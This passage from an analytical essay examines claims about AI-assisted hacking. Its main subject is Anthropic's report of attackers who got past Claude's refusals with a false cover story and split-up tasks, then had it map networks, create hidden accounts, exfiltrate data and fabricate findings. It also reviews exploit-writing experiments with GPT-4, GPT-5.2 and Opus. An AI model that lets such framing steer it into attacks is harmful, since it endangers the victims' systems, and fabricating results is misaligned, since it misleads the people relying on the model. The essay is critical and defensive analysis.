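Working time does not fit well either. Claude accounts for 95 to 97 percent of the time in Anthropic's two examples if the short times are paired with each other and the long times with each other. Its share falls as low as 86 percent only if the operator's slowest work is paired with Claude's fastest.

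Counting the steps listed in the two examples comes closest. For the exploit, Anthropic listed 14 steps by Claude and two by the operator, so Claude did 88 percent. For the database, it listed nine and two, or 82 percent. Both figures are within the range, and counting steps fits Graham's reference to tasks. This may be a coincidence, since Anthropic never said it had counted steps. If it did, the result would depend on how finely the list divided the work. For example, Claude's "maps attack surface" and the operator's "approves exploitation" would each count as one step.

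Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude. Its records therefore left out any work the operators did by hand or with other software, as well as the weeks or months somebody may have spent on the framework. To state a share of "total effort", Anthropic had to guess how much of this work there was.

CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* quotes Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks, but said there were things outsiders still did not know, including how often people had to intervene.

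Headlines often gave only the upper end of the range. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic’s AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* opens by stating that hackers "automated 90%" of the campaign. It also attributes a phrase about "10-15 skilled operators" to Anthropic's report, which does not contain that phrase.

### What the speed of the attack proves

Anthropic argued that the pace of the operation "proves" that the model was acting autonomously and not just advising someone. At the peak, requests arrived several times a second, faster than anyone can type, especially while following several targets. At three requests a second spread over 30 targets, for example, each target would have received one every ten seconds throughout the peak.

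The speed of the requests is good evidence that a program was sending them. It is weaker evidence that Claude was choosing what to do next, because a conventional scanner also runs hundreds of checks faster than a person could, in an order a programmer set in advance. Telling the two apart would require checking whether Claude's next step changed in a sensible way after an unexpected result.

Anthropic's description of the framework doesn't make clear whether Claude or ordinary code planned the attacks. In one passage, Anthropic wrote that the attackers used Claude "as an orchestration system" that broke attacks into smaller tasks for other copies of Claude. In the next paragraph, it wrote that Claude carried out technical actions while "the orchestration logic" kept track of the attack and moved it from phase to phase. If that logic was ordinary code, people fixed the overall plan when they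 wrote it, and Claude filled in the steps. The system was more autonomous if Claude did the planning. Code may have directed some parts of the attack while Claude planned others.

Other details support Anthropic's description of the attack as autonomous. Claude worked out on its own which credentials gave access to which systems. In the database example, it created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results to a "local system" before the operator approved anything. Anthropic did not explain whose system that was. If it belonged to the attackers, the data had left the victim's network before the operator decided what to take, so the final approval did not control whether data left.

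### Why attackers would get better results than everyone else

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could make the models do things that nobody else could. According to Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), he asked why the models gave attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time while other users got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips", meaning flattery, refusals and fabrications.

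Tentler seems to have read the percentage as a success rate. Anthropic had claimed that Claude did most of the work, but Claude could have done much of that work badly. The attackers got fabrications too, and they avoided refusals, at least for a while, by telling Claude a false story and hiding the purpose of each task.

His question is still reasonable, because attackers and legitimate testers were using the same models. Ars Technica reported that developers and security researchers were still describing only incremental gains from AI. But some legitimate users, including XBOW and DARPA's finalists, had automated a great deal by the time Anthropic published its report. CyberScoop mentioned that New York University researchers had automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a similar framework.

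These groups had all built a framework around the model. Jacob Klein, the head of threat intelligence at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that GTG-1002's framework was "the hardest part of this entire system" and that people had done that work. Most professionals who try out a chatbot or a coding agent have no such framework. GTG-1002's results are therefore less surprising than Tentler thought, but human engineers contributed more to them than the "80 to 90 percent" figure suggests.

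### A handful of breaches

Ars Technica questioned the value of removing people from the process if so few attacks succeeded. Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, estimated the success rate at 10 to 17 percent in SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, which corresponds to three to five breaches out of 30. VentureBeat put the number of breaches at four. CyberScoop wrongly reported in its opening sentence that the group had breached at least 30 organisations.

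Four break-ins out of 30 targets is a success rate of 13 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 4 to 31 percent. Bell thought the low rate could mean that the defences had worked or that the AI approach had serious limits. The rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows how often a skilled human team would have broken into the same organisations. They included large technology companies and government agencies, which are among the harder targets.

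The result can also be judged by breaches per person, not just by the success rate per target. Suppose ten people working by hand would have breached eight of the 30 targets. That is twice as many as the attackers breached with Claude, but less than one per person, while a single operator achieved four if Graham's estimate is right. The AI system would be more useful to an intelligence service that wants whatever it can get from a long list, but a service that needs the files of one ministry would prefer the ten people.

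The number of successful breaches is also weak evidence of how autonomous the attacks were, since a worm that fails on 99 percent of the machines it attacks still runs without human help. The number is relevant to a different claim, that AI made the group more effective, and Ars Technica was right that Anthropic had not compared the group's results with those of older methods.

### Invented findings and the people who checked them

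Anthropic itself reported the strongest evidence against a high degree of autonomy. Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have working credentials that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check "all claimed results" carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

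Bell saw a tension between these admissions and the claim of 80 to 90 percent autonomy. The times Anthropic reported add to it. In the database example, the operator took five to 20 minutes to review two to six hours of Claude's work. A person can test a stolen password in seconds, but establishing that a supposed secret is already public takes longer. Either the operators checked less carefully than Anthropic implied, or they did some of the checking where Anthropic could not see it. If they did, humans did more of the work than Anthropic's records show.

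Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, also cited the invented credentials when she questioned the 90 percent figure. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, she said that chaining complex phases of an attack without human validation was still difficult. She called the operation "a hybrid model" and thought existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar savings. Seun Ajao, who teaches data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, found many of the details plausible but thought the story was probably overstated. He took Anthropic's admission of errors as a sign that the company was describing something real.

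Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "the most autonomous misuse we've seen", but acknowledged that a person reviewed Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude attacked them. "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic," he said. CyberScoop counted at least four steps in Anthropic's diagram where a person checked Claude's output or sent Claude back to work.

Graham told Congress in his written testimony that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at several points and that the invented results had limited its effectiveness. The House Committee on Homeland Security had already used more modest wording than Anthropic, describing the operation as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

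"Partially autonomous" fits the published evidence better than the phrase in Anthropic's summary, "largely executed without human intervention". A person had to approve each major escalation and check the results. But between those steps, Claude seems to have worked for hours on tasks that would have kept a skilled person busy, and none of the critics showed otherwise.

### Old tools and the program that directed them

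The security researcher Kevin Beaumont told Ars Technica, "The threat actors aren't inventing something new here." He wrote on LinkedIn that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". He also objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise.

Anthropic agreed with him about the tools, writing that the attackers relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source software and put their own effort into connecting it. Graham confirmed that the campaign produced no attack technique new to practitioners. The dispute was about how much this matters. The zero-days of 2021 showed that capable human attackers rarely need anything new either.

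Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared AI with Metasploit. In their view, the toolkit was useful but had not made hackers much more capable or their attacks more severe. The comparison is only partly convincing, because Metasploit users still have to choose an exploit, read the result and decide what to try next, while Claude did much of that work, according to Anthropic.

Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, thought critics were focusing on the wrong thing. He told Live Science that the attacks themselves were "trivial and not scary", but that he was worried about AI directing most of the sequence. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, made a similar argument at the hearing. He accepted that the methods might not be new, but said that AI was reducing the time, cost and skill needed for an attack.

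This is the distinction Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind had drawn between throughput uplift and capability uplift. Beaumont's objection counts against the idea that Claude gave the group new capabilities, but not against the idea that one person could now attack many more targets. Klein told CyberScoop that the operator had been able "to scale themselves fairly dramatically", which is a claim about throughput.

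Even that claim needs a comparison with ordinary automation. Ajao pointed out that state-backed groups had automated parts of their work for years. Easterly asked which tasks AI had accelerated and which "could have been done with standard tooling". Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, accepted that Claude offered speed and scale but asked whether, given its errors, attackers would choose it over other kinds of automation. If scripts could have done the work of five of the ten people in Graham's estimate, Claude replaced only the other five. Anthropic did not publish anything that would let outsiders work out how much scripts could have done.

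### How much skill the attackers needed

Anthropic concluded that less experienced groups with fewer resources could "now potentially" carry out attacks on this scale. Klein went further, telling VentureBeat that work which once required specialised skills "now requires basic prompting knowledge". He also told the Wall Street Journal that the hackers had attacked "literally with the click of a button".

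GTG-1002 is poor evidence for this, because its one-click attacks depended on skilled work done beforehand. Anthropic described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Graham said it had invested heavily and spread its work over many accounts, using a private network to hide where the traffic came from. Klein told CyberScoop that an operator entered a target and clicked a button, and a framework that people had already built did the rest.

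A beginner might get the same result by obtaining a finished framework, as "script kiddies" did with programs others had written. Each attack would then take less skill, but experts would still have to build the framework first. RAND's later test of Claude Code is better evidence that beginners could manage without such a framework, though it is still indirect.

### Practitioners who thought the report significant

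Some network defenders and security writers were more impressed than Tentler and Beaumont. mbgsec (2025), a security blogger who annotated the report, singled out the step in which Claude matched stolen credentials to the systems they opened, calling it "a huge AI-based boost for attackers". That judgement concerns one tedious task inside the network and does not depend on whether Claude did 50 or 90 percent of the operation.

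Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, also saw a gain in speed and scale, but only for attackers who care more about hacking everything than about staying hidden. He expected Western governments to keep to slower methods. If he is right, a low success rate and easily detected tools would matter much less to GTG-1002 than to an agency trying to remain unnoticed for years.

Lee, who has investigated intrusions by state-backed groups, described the case as a shift "from assistance to agency". Earlier attackers had used AI to write better phishing emails or speed up their scripts, but this group had let it conduct most of the attack. Lee concluded that defenders might get their first warning only when an attack was already under way, because the attackers had researched vulnerabilities and developed exploits inside Anthropic's systems, where the victims' security teams could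 not have seen them.

Part of this problem is old, since attackers have always written their exploits on machines that their victims cannot monitor. Lee overstated his case when he placed the reconnaissance inside Anthropic's systems as well, because Claude had to send traffic to the targets to map them, and a watchful target could have noticed it. He also repeated a request rate that Anthropic had corrected a month earlier. His point about time is stronger. An agent that reads each result and acts on it at once leaves defenders less time between the first scan and the theft, even if it must stop a few times for a person's approval.

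## Evidence that outsiders can check

Almost every figure in the argument over GTG-1002's autonomy came from records that only Anthropic could see. Many practitioners objected to this as much as to the 80 to 90 percent claim. People in security who announce an intrusion or an exploit normally publish enough for outsiders to check at least part of their account. Anthropic published much less than that, as had the University of Illinois researchers in 2024.

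### What threat reports and exploit papers normally contain

A threat report describes an intrusion or a group of attackers so that other organisations can protect themselves. According to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, an offensive security specialist who goes by djnn wrote three days after Anthropic's announcement that these reports usually include domain names and addresses from the attack, digital fingerprints of malicious files, the attackers' tools and some recommendations. Many reports also refer to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques, so that different investigators describe the same behaviour in the same terms.

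| Part of a threat report | What an outsider can test with it |
|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Whether the same attackers have been in the outsider's own network |
| Tools and techniques | Whether existing security products would detect the attack, and whether the tools could do what the report describes |
| Basis for attribution | Whether the evidence points to the named group or would fit others equally well |
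| Timeline | Whether the events match the logs of victims and internet providers |

Toby Murray, a security researcher at the University of Melbourne, considers indicators the most important of these. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Murray (2025) pointed out that CISA and agencies in other countries had recently published detailed indicators for a different Chinese espionage operation that was still under way.

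Some public reports leave the indicators out. Trend Micro's *2026 H1 APT Report* (2026), for example, summarises half a year of activity by state-aligned groups and refers readers to a separate series on the security company's own platform for indicators and technical details.

An exploit paper has a different purpose, which is to show that an attack works and how. It normally offers three things:

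- The exploit's code and the vulnerable version of the software. Other people can run the code and see whether the flaw is real.
- A trace, meaning a log of what the attacker or agent did and how the target responded. For an AI agent, this shows whether it wrote its exploit or downloaded one, and where a person helped.
- Steps for reproducing the result, including the prompts, the model version and the set-up of the target. With these, others can measure the success rate themselves and try a conventional tool such as sqlmap on the same target.

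### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic's full report runs to 13 pages and contains no addresses, domain names or file fingerprints. It describes the attackers' tools only by type, such as "password crackers". The only vulnerability it identifies by type is server-side request forgery, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf. The report gives no product name or CVE identifier for it, so server owners could not tell whether they ran the affected software.

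Murray concluded that defenders could not tell whether this campaign had also reached them. djnn asked how a response team was supposed to recognise an AI agent in its network. BleepingComputer reported in *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) that Anthropic did not answer its request for technical information.

Kevin Beaumont wrote on Mastodon that the report's practical effect on defenders should be close to zero, since existing products would probably detect the group's open-source tools. He thought Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being "called out over that".

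Other practitioners agreed with much of Beaumont's reasoning. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, said in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* that there was "nothing new to defend against here", although defenders would have less time to react. But Beaumont's last step is a guess about Anthropic's intentions, and the missing list also fits the explanation given by Anthropic's Jacob Klein. He told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to release them to the general public.

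If Beaumont is right about existing products, the missing indicators harmed defence less than the critics suggested, because new detection rules would have added little. Their absence hindered verification more. With the indicators, an organisation could have searched its old logs for the attackers' addresses, and a match would have been independent evidence that the campaign took place.

*Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, from heise online, mentions Hexstrike, a publicly available package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, though it still needs a lot of human expertise. Outsiders could therefore test whether a framework like GTG-1002's could work, but not whether the group had used one against 30 organisations.

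### The case for naming China

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but gave no reasons in either the full report or the shorter post. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored attackers, and that its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. He said its operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. He also said there was other evidence that he could not reveal.

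The infrastructure overlap is potentially the strongest of these reasons. If attackers reuse a server that earlier investigations tied to a known group, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. But nobody can check the overlap without knowing which servers were involved. The other reasons are weaker. Many intelligence services would like access to large technology companies and government agencies. China shares its time zone with several other countries, and an attacker who wants to look Chinese can keep Chinese office hours.

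Tiffany Saade, the Cisco researcher, thought parts of the story did not fit a Chinese spy agency. She found it odd that a group with access to private models would use a major American one, whose maker was likely to notice. She suggested that the attackers had wanted to be seen, perhaps to send Washington a message. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why China's hackers needed Anthropic if China was doing so well in AI.

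Their puzzle is only weak evidence against the attribution, because other groups seem to have made the same choice. The Stack pointed out that OpenAI had already reported suspected China-linked attackers using its models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes another case, in which Chinese-speaking operators used Claude for espionage against about 50 organisations. Anthropic gave much more detail about these operators, placing them in Changsha and identifying two as undergraduates. One of the two had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

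In the same report, Anthropic called the November 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored". It did not explain the softer wording, which may not reflect a change of mind. Still, "suspected" is closer to what an outsider can conclude from the published evidence. China's embassy in Washington had called the attribution "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Readers can learn little from that denial, since a government would probably deny such an operation whether or not it was responsible.

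### One correction and no independent confirmation

Anthropic's shorter post originally put the peak speed of the attack at "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, the day after publication, the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The difference is large, since 2,000 requests a second is more than 600 times as fast as three.

The correction did not defeat Anthropic's argument from speed, because both rates are too fast for a person typing. Anthropic was also open about the change and printed the old and new wording together. But it had released no request logs, so outsiders could not calculate the rate themselves.

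Official bodies later repeated Anthropic's account, which could make it look better confirmed than it was. The House Committee on Homeland Security cited the company's findings when it requested testimony in November 2025. Logan Graham then repeated the main claims to the committee under oath. The oath made lying riskier, but he was still speaking for the company that had made the claims.

ATT&CK now has an entry for the campaign. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists 26 techniques and attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus" group. The entry supplies the technique list that djnn had found missing, but it doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's account. All 26 techniques have the same single reference, and the descriptions closely follow Anthropic's report. MITRE went further than Anthropic in one place, writing that the attackers took data out "over Claude", whereas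 Anthropic had written only that Claude downloaded results to a "local system".

Fox Business reported in November 2025 that independent agencies had not confirmed the link to China. Since then, no victim, government agency or recipient of the private indicators appears to have published its own evidence about the campaign.

Such evidence would have to come from someone who saw the victims' side of the attack. Anthropic could read what the attackers asked Claude to do, but could see the victims' networks only through Claude's work. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had reported that a suspected Chinese group, UTA0388, was using language models. Volexity could study the attacks but not the group's AI accounts, so it inferred the use of AI from the group's nonsensical decisions and the pace and variety of its campaigns. It warned that no single piece of evidence could settle the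 question, and published indicators.

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company disclosed the attack, and OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out, released a technical report. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research also published reports. Readers could therefore compare the accounts of the victim, the developer and outside investigators.

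### How much victims and investigations explain

Anthropic had good reasons to keep some details private. A breached company may need to inform its own customers and regulators before its name becomes public. Investigators may be watching a server and not want its users to know. If Anthropic fully explained how it attributed the attack, the attackers would also learn which habits had given them away.

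Representative Shri Thanedar told the December hearing that a 2015 US law encourages companies to share data about threats by giving them privacy and liability protection. He said the law was due to expire the following month.

These reasons do not cover everything Anthropic left out. Anthropic could have named an open-source password cracker without identifying a victim. It could also have given the exact number of breaches, the number of times operators stepped in, and the share of credentials Claude claimed to have stolen that were invented. Easterly had asked for this kind of information, including failures and "friction points", so that defenders could learn from the case. Publishing an address would not have revealed to the attackers that Anthropic had caught them, because it had banned their accounts weeks earlier.

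Anthropic's report of September 2026 suggests that the company could have disclosed more. For several groups, it published indicators such as the internet addresses they attacked from and the places they sent stolen data. It named a Russian espionage group's malware, connected the group to Midnight Blizzard, a publicly known attacker, and pointed readers to a Microsoft report on the same method of delivering malware. It did this while describing the victims only in general terms, such as "a North African government technology authority".

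The Russian group had its own malware, which leaves more distinctive traces than the open-source tools GTG-1002 used, and this difference favours Anthropic. But GTG-1002 ran dedicated servers, and Klein said that Anthropic had shared indicators privately, so there were some to share.

Private sharing helps the organisations that receive the information but does little for a small manufacturer that isn't included. It also cannot resolve a public dispute unless a recipient says publicly what it found.

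### The prompts withheld in 2024

The Illinois researchers had also kept their evidence semi-private, withholding their prompts but offering the April 2024 one on request. Their ethical case for doing so needs four premises:

1. The prompt makes an ordinary language model a much more effective attacker.
2. If the researchers published it, anyone with access to the model could copy it.
3. Some of those people would use it against real websites, many of which have similar flaws.
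4. Researchers who want to check the result can ask for the prompt, so withholding it costs science little.

The February website experiment gives some support to the first premise, because GPT-4's score fell sharply when the researchers removed the detailed prompt and the documents about web attacks.

Rohlf argued that publication would do little harm. He said that the attacks were not new, that security specialists value open discussion because it helps them build defences, and that details of the prompts and test sites were unlikely to put anyone at risk. His later list of public exploits strengthened this argument, since attackers could already download working code for those flaws.

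Rohlf was clearly right about the February test sites. The researchers had built them for the experiment and no one else depended on them, so publishing them would have endangered nobody. His answer is less complete for the prompts, because a public exploit works against one flaw, while a good general prompt might help an agent attack many, including some with no public exploit.

The danger of releasing the prompt depended on how capable the agent was, which was the question in dispute. If GPT-4 did little that sqlmap could not do, the prompt would have given attackers almost nothing, but caution made sense if the agent was as capable as the researchers believed. They justified withholding the best evidence of the agent's capability by saying it was dangerous, so readers had to take that capability largely on trust. Their caution was understandable, because they had to decide about publication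 before anyone else could assess the risk.

The fourth premise is also doubtful. A private copy might let one academic group repeat the experiment, but much of the criticism came from practitioners who read the papers and replied on their own sites within days, using only what was public. The April paper listed most of the vulnerabilities it tested by CVE identifier, which allowed Rohlf to look for existing exploits.

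The researchers could have published more without releasing the prompt. A list of the web pages that GPT-4 opened in April would have shown whether it had downloaded its exploits, and would have given attackers almost no new information, because the pages were already public. The same laboratory later released the code and data for CVE-Bench, which allowed an outsider to discover that the automatic grader sometimes crashed and recorded the crash as a failed attack.

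### An 80 percent figure and a ransomware discovery

In two episodes from 2025, claims about ransomware contained details specific enough for outsiders to check. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

In the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, researchers at the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security claimed that about 80 percent of ransomware attacks used AI. The figure appears to have counted attacks by groups the researchers believed were using AI, so wrongly including one busy group could have added many attacks to the total.

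Beaumont, who tracks many of these groups, objected that the paper described nearly all the major ones as AI users without evidence, including Emotet, malware that he said had been gone for years. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the 2017 WannaCry outbreak, also ridiculed the paper. MIT Sloan withdrew it. The withdrawal shows only that the paper had not established how many ransomware groups use AI, not that few do.

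The other episode began in August 2025, when the Slovak security company ESET announced the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. The program used an openly available OpenAI model to write malicious scripts as it ran. ESET had found it on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious files, and cautioned that it looked like a proof of concept or unfinished work. Researchers at New York University then contacted the company, and PromptLock turned out to be their prototype, built for an academic study.

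ESET had described the code correctly, but the explanation of its origin changed. PromptLock was now evidence that academics could build such a program, rather than a sign that criminals were developing one. Its developers could recognise it because ESET had published technical details and file fingerprints. If GTG-1002's servers or tools had a similarly innocent or unexpected explanation, nobody outside Anthropic's circle could have recognised them from the report.

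### What a motive can and cannot show

Some critics attributed Anthropic's report to self-interest. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. He told US Senator Chris Murphy that the senator was being manipulated by people who wanted regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to benefit the companies they cover. The security researcher Daniel Card dismissed the report as "marketing guff".

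Anthropic did have something to gain from its report. The report presented Anthropic's model as powerful enough to replace a team of hackers, and recommended that security teams start using AI, which Anthropic sells, for defence.

A motive like this is a good reason to ask for evidence and to give little weight to claims made without it. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a largely automated espionage campaign took place. If Anthropic would have announced one whether or not it had happened, the announcement should leave that estimate at 30 percent. The motive is no reason to lower it to 5 percent, which would require evidence against the account itself, such as an impossible figure or contrary findings from a victim.

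LeCun's more specific theory also fits the report poorly. GTG-1002 used a closed model on accounts that Anthropic could monitor and ban, so the case is not an obvious warning about open-source models, although someone could use it to argue that closed models are easier to police. Anthropic called for better safeguards, detection and threat sharing, not for new laws or limits on open models. The report also included facts that a pure advertisement would probably have left out, such as that Claude had made up credentials.

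Readers could discount the critics for the same reason. LeCun worked for a company that had released open models and would have suffered from rules against them. Security companies that say existing products can handle AI-driven attacks sell those products.

Anthropic's record is a better reason for caution than its motives. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, claimed in a post that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities of the kind state-backed attackers use, with only "trivial prompting". Heelan, the exploit specialist, examined the example and said Opus appeared to have made up both the bug and its fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad audience of non-experts. The episode shows that the company had once published a security claim that failed an expert's check, though one bad example does not discredit a different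 report a year later.

Safe Security and ESET, the companies in the two ransomware stories, also had a commercial motive, since both sell protection against attacks and could benefit from alarm about AI. Yet ESET's technical description withstood scrutiny, and the MIT Sloan paper did not.

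## A flaw in a study and a limit of the models

Heelan's check in 2024 discredited Anthropic's example of a bug found by Opus. It was only weak evidence about whether Opus could find other bugs, and no evidence about models that did not exist yet. Critics of AI hacking results often ran together three different claims:

- The study does not show that the model can do it.
- The model cannot do it.
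- Language models will not be able to do it soon.

Evidence that refutes a criticism of a study may not refute a claim about the model's limits or a forecast about later models. For example, there is a dispute over whether GPT-4 wrote its exploits in April 2024 or downloaded them. A log showing that it wrote them would answer the criticism of the study. If the log showed downloads instead, GPT-4 might still have been able to write the exploits. Testing it again without web access would show more about its abilities, but little about those of its successors. A success by a 2026 model would refute a forecast that no such model was coming, but it would not correct a flaw in the 2024 study.

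### What the critics wrote

| Critic | Statement | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Rohlf, February 2024 | The results did not convince him of a significant new offensive capability "just yet" | The study and the models of the time |
| Rohlf, April 2024 | The research "does not prove or demonstrate" that GPT-4 can generate exploits | The study |
| Rohlf, April 2024 | That AI is dangerous for security is "simply not true of current state of the art models" | The models of the time |
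| Taggart, April 2024 | "Without seeing the exploit itself, I am dubious" | The study |
| Taggart, April 2024 | There is no danger of "GPT-4 becoming an exploit dev" | GPT-4 |

The abilities of later models do not refute any of these statements, because each concerns either a particular study or the models of early 2024. But Rohlf wrote in his titles, without naming a model or a date, that agents "cannot" hack websites or exploit one-day vulnerabilities. He was negating the papers' own titles, but taken literally, his titles are wrong about the agents of 2026.

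Rohlf is more careful in the text than in the April title, but sometimes shifts from one claim to another. Rohlf wrote in one sentence that GPT-4 was not rediscovering the vulnerabilities and that nobody had proved it was writing new exploits, but the lack of proof supports only the second claim.

He tested the model itself once, giving GPT-4 only a CVE description, apparently that of the runc flaw, and it failed to produce an exploit. By his own account, the description left out a detail that the attack needs and the public exploits contain. A human expert would also have had to find that detail elsewhere, so the failure is poor evidence of a limit in GPT-4.

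Rohlf and Taggart both doubted the experiment but credited the model with some of the ability it tested. Rohlf thought parts of the study made GPT-4 look worse than it was. Fang and colleagues had suspected that the Chinese description of the Hertzbeat flaw confused their agent, but when Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description, it explained the text and the code in detail. He also expected better browser software to solve the agent's trouble with the menus in Iris. Taggart would have been "shocked" if a modern language model could not write a proof of concept for cross-site scripting.

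Taggart's objection to the 33 percent identification rate also concerned only the study. He listed five types of security flaw that the test covered and thought random guessing would do as well. He was right if naming the type was enough to count as identifying the flaw. Someone who picks one of five types at random has a 67 percent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of being right at least once in five attempts.

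### Few of them made forecasts

Neither Rohlf nor Taggart predicted in these posts that language models would remain unable to write exploits. Koshy came closer to such a prediction when he compared AI to the Hindenburg, since airships soon disappeared, but he was writing about the "present" state of the field, and the comparison is too vague to test. In September 2024, a specialist whom Gregory (2024) interviewed for IBM called language models a "co-pilot for hacking" that needs human instruction. This claim is broader because it covers all language models, but it still describes those that existed at the time. The specialist also said they had become much better at guiding a human attacker over the previous six months.

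The critiques did not justify expecting little from AI for years, though a reader could have come away with that expectation. The critics gave no reason why the obstacles would last. They cited missing logs, public exploits and the weaknesses of one model, none of which applied to future systems.

Even people who measure AI hacking ability have had to revise their estimates of its growth quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of hacking tasks that leading models can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time an expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth from just under threefold to almost sixfold.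 Two newer models then exceeded that trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a faster trend or a single jump.

Rohlf did make one forecast, that AI would favour defenders. He expected the models in training in February 2024 to give them "a significant advantage", and in April he said the potential benefit to defenders was "orders of magnitude" greater than the benefit to attackers. The experience of software maintainers in 2026, described below, provides some evidence on whether he was right.

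### Exploits for a flaw with no public exploit

Rohlf had said that a true test of GPT-4 would give it the CVE description and no way to search the internet. Heelan's QuickJS experiment instead avoided the problem of copying by using a flaw that had never been public. The agents had more to work with than a CVE description, because they could read the program's source code and run it in a debugger.

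Heelan built one agent on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and another on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. He gave them six scenarios with different protections and goals, such as starting a command shell, writing a file or connecting back to an attacker's server. In some scenarios he also ruled out shortcuts, such as exploits that assume a fixed position in memory. The agents first worked out how to use the flaw to read and change the program's memory at will, then used that access to pursue each goal. Together they wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four.

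A program checked each result, so no person or language model had to judge whether the agent had succeeded. When the goal was to start a shell, for example, the program listened on a network port and sent the shell a command to connect to that port. QuickJS cannot normally open network connections or start other programs, so a connection proved that the exploit worked.

In the hardest scenario, the agent had to write a given text to a file, which takes several function calls in a row. A shadow stack, which keeps a protected record of where each function should return, blocked the usual way of chaining such calls, and a sandbox stopped the agent from starting a shell instead. GPT-5.2 chained seven calls through the routine that runs when a program exits. The successful run took just over three hours and cost about $50, or close to $150 including the other agents running in parallel. The agents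 solved most of the other challenges in under an hour, and a full-length run with Opus cost about $30.

Heelan's result would refute any 2024 forecast that language models would be unable to write original exploits two years later. Heelan also released the code, the exploits and the raw data, so Taggart and Rohlf's objection to the April 2024 paper does not apply.

Heelan cautioned that QuickJS has about a tenth as much code as the equivalent parts of Chrome and Firefox, and is at least ten times less complex. He also noted that the exploits relied on known gaps in the protections and did not defeat any protection in a new, general way. But he said human exploit writers normally do the same.

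In a later Anthropic test on Firefox, Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits from eight of 18 patches. This reduces the first concern, although the model could see from the patches where the flaws were. Success on hard targets was still rare. In September 2026, Anthropic tried several models on 100 tasks chosen at random from an internal set of exploitation problems. Mythos Preview took full control of the program in 6 percent of attempts and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, in 4 percent, the company reported in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, never did.

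### Forescout's tests a year apart

Heelan is an expert who built his own agents. In 2025, the security company Forescout tested whether an inexperienced attacker could get useful results, and it repeated the test with few changes in 2026. Its staff wrote simple prompts of the kind such an attacker might use. Two tasks involved finding a known flaw in a small program, and two involved exploiting one.

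In 2025, 55 percent of the 50 models failed to find flaws and 93 percent failed to exploit them. In 2026, all eight models found both flaws, and half wrote at least one working exploit. These figures exaggerate the improvement, because the 2025 group included many weak models, some of them sold on criminal forums, while Forescout chose the 2026 group from strong ones. The three leading commercial models of 2025 are a fairer comparison.

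| Task | Three leading commercial models, 2025 | Eight models, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a simple memory error | 3 | 8 |
| Find a less obvious memory error | 0 (3 partly right) | 8 |
| Write a simple exploit | 3, with a researcher's help | 4, alone |
| Write a harder exploit | 2, with a researcher's help | 2, alone |

The main change in exploit development was that the models no longer needed a person. In 2025, a researcher carried out the instructions that the models gave in a chat, whereas the agents of 2026 had a terminal and worked from one prompt. Working without a researcher could also hurt performance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro failed the harder exploit, which its predecessor had managed with help. Forescout observed that minor typing errors in commands distracted the model until it abandoned its plan.

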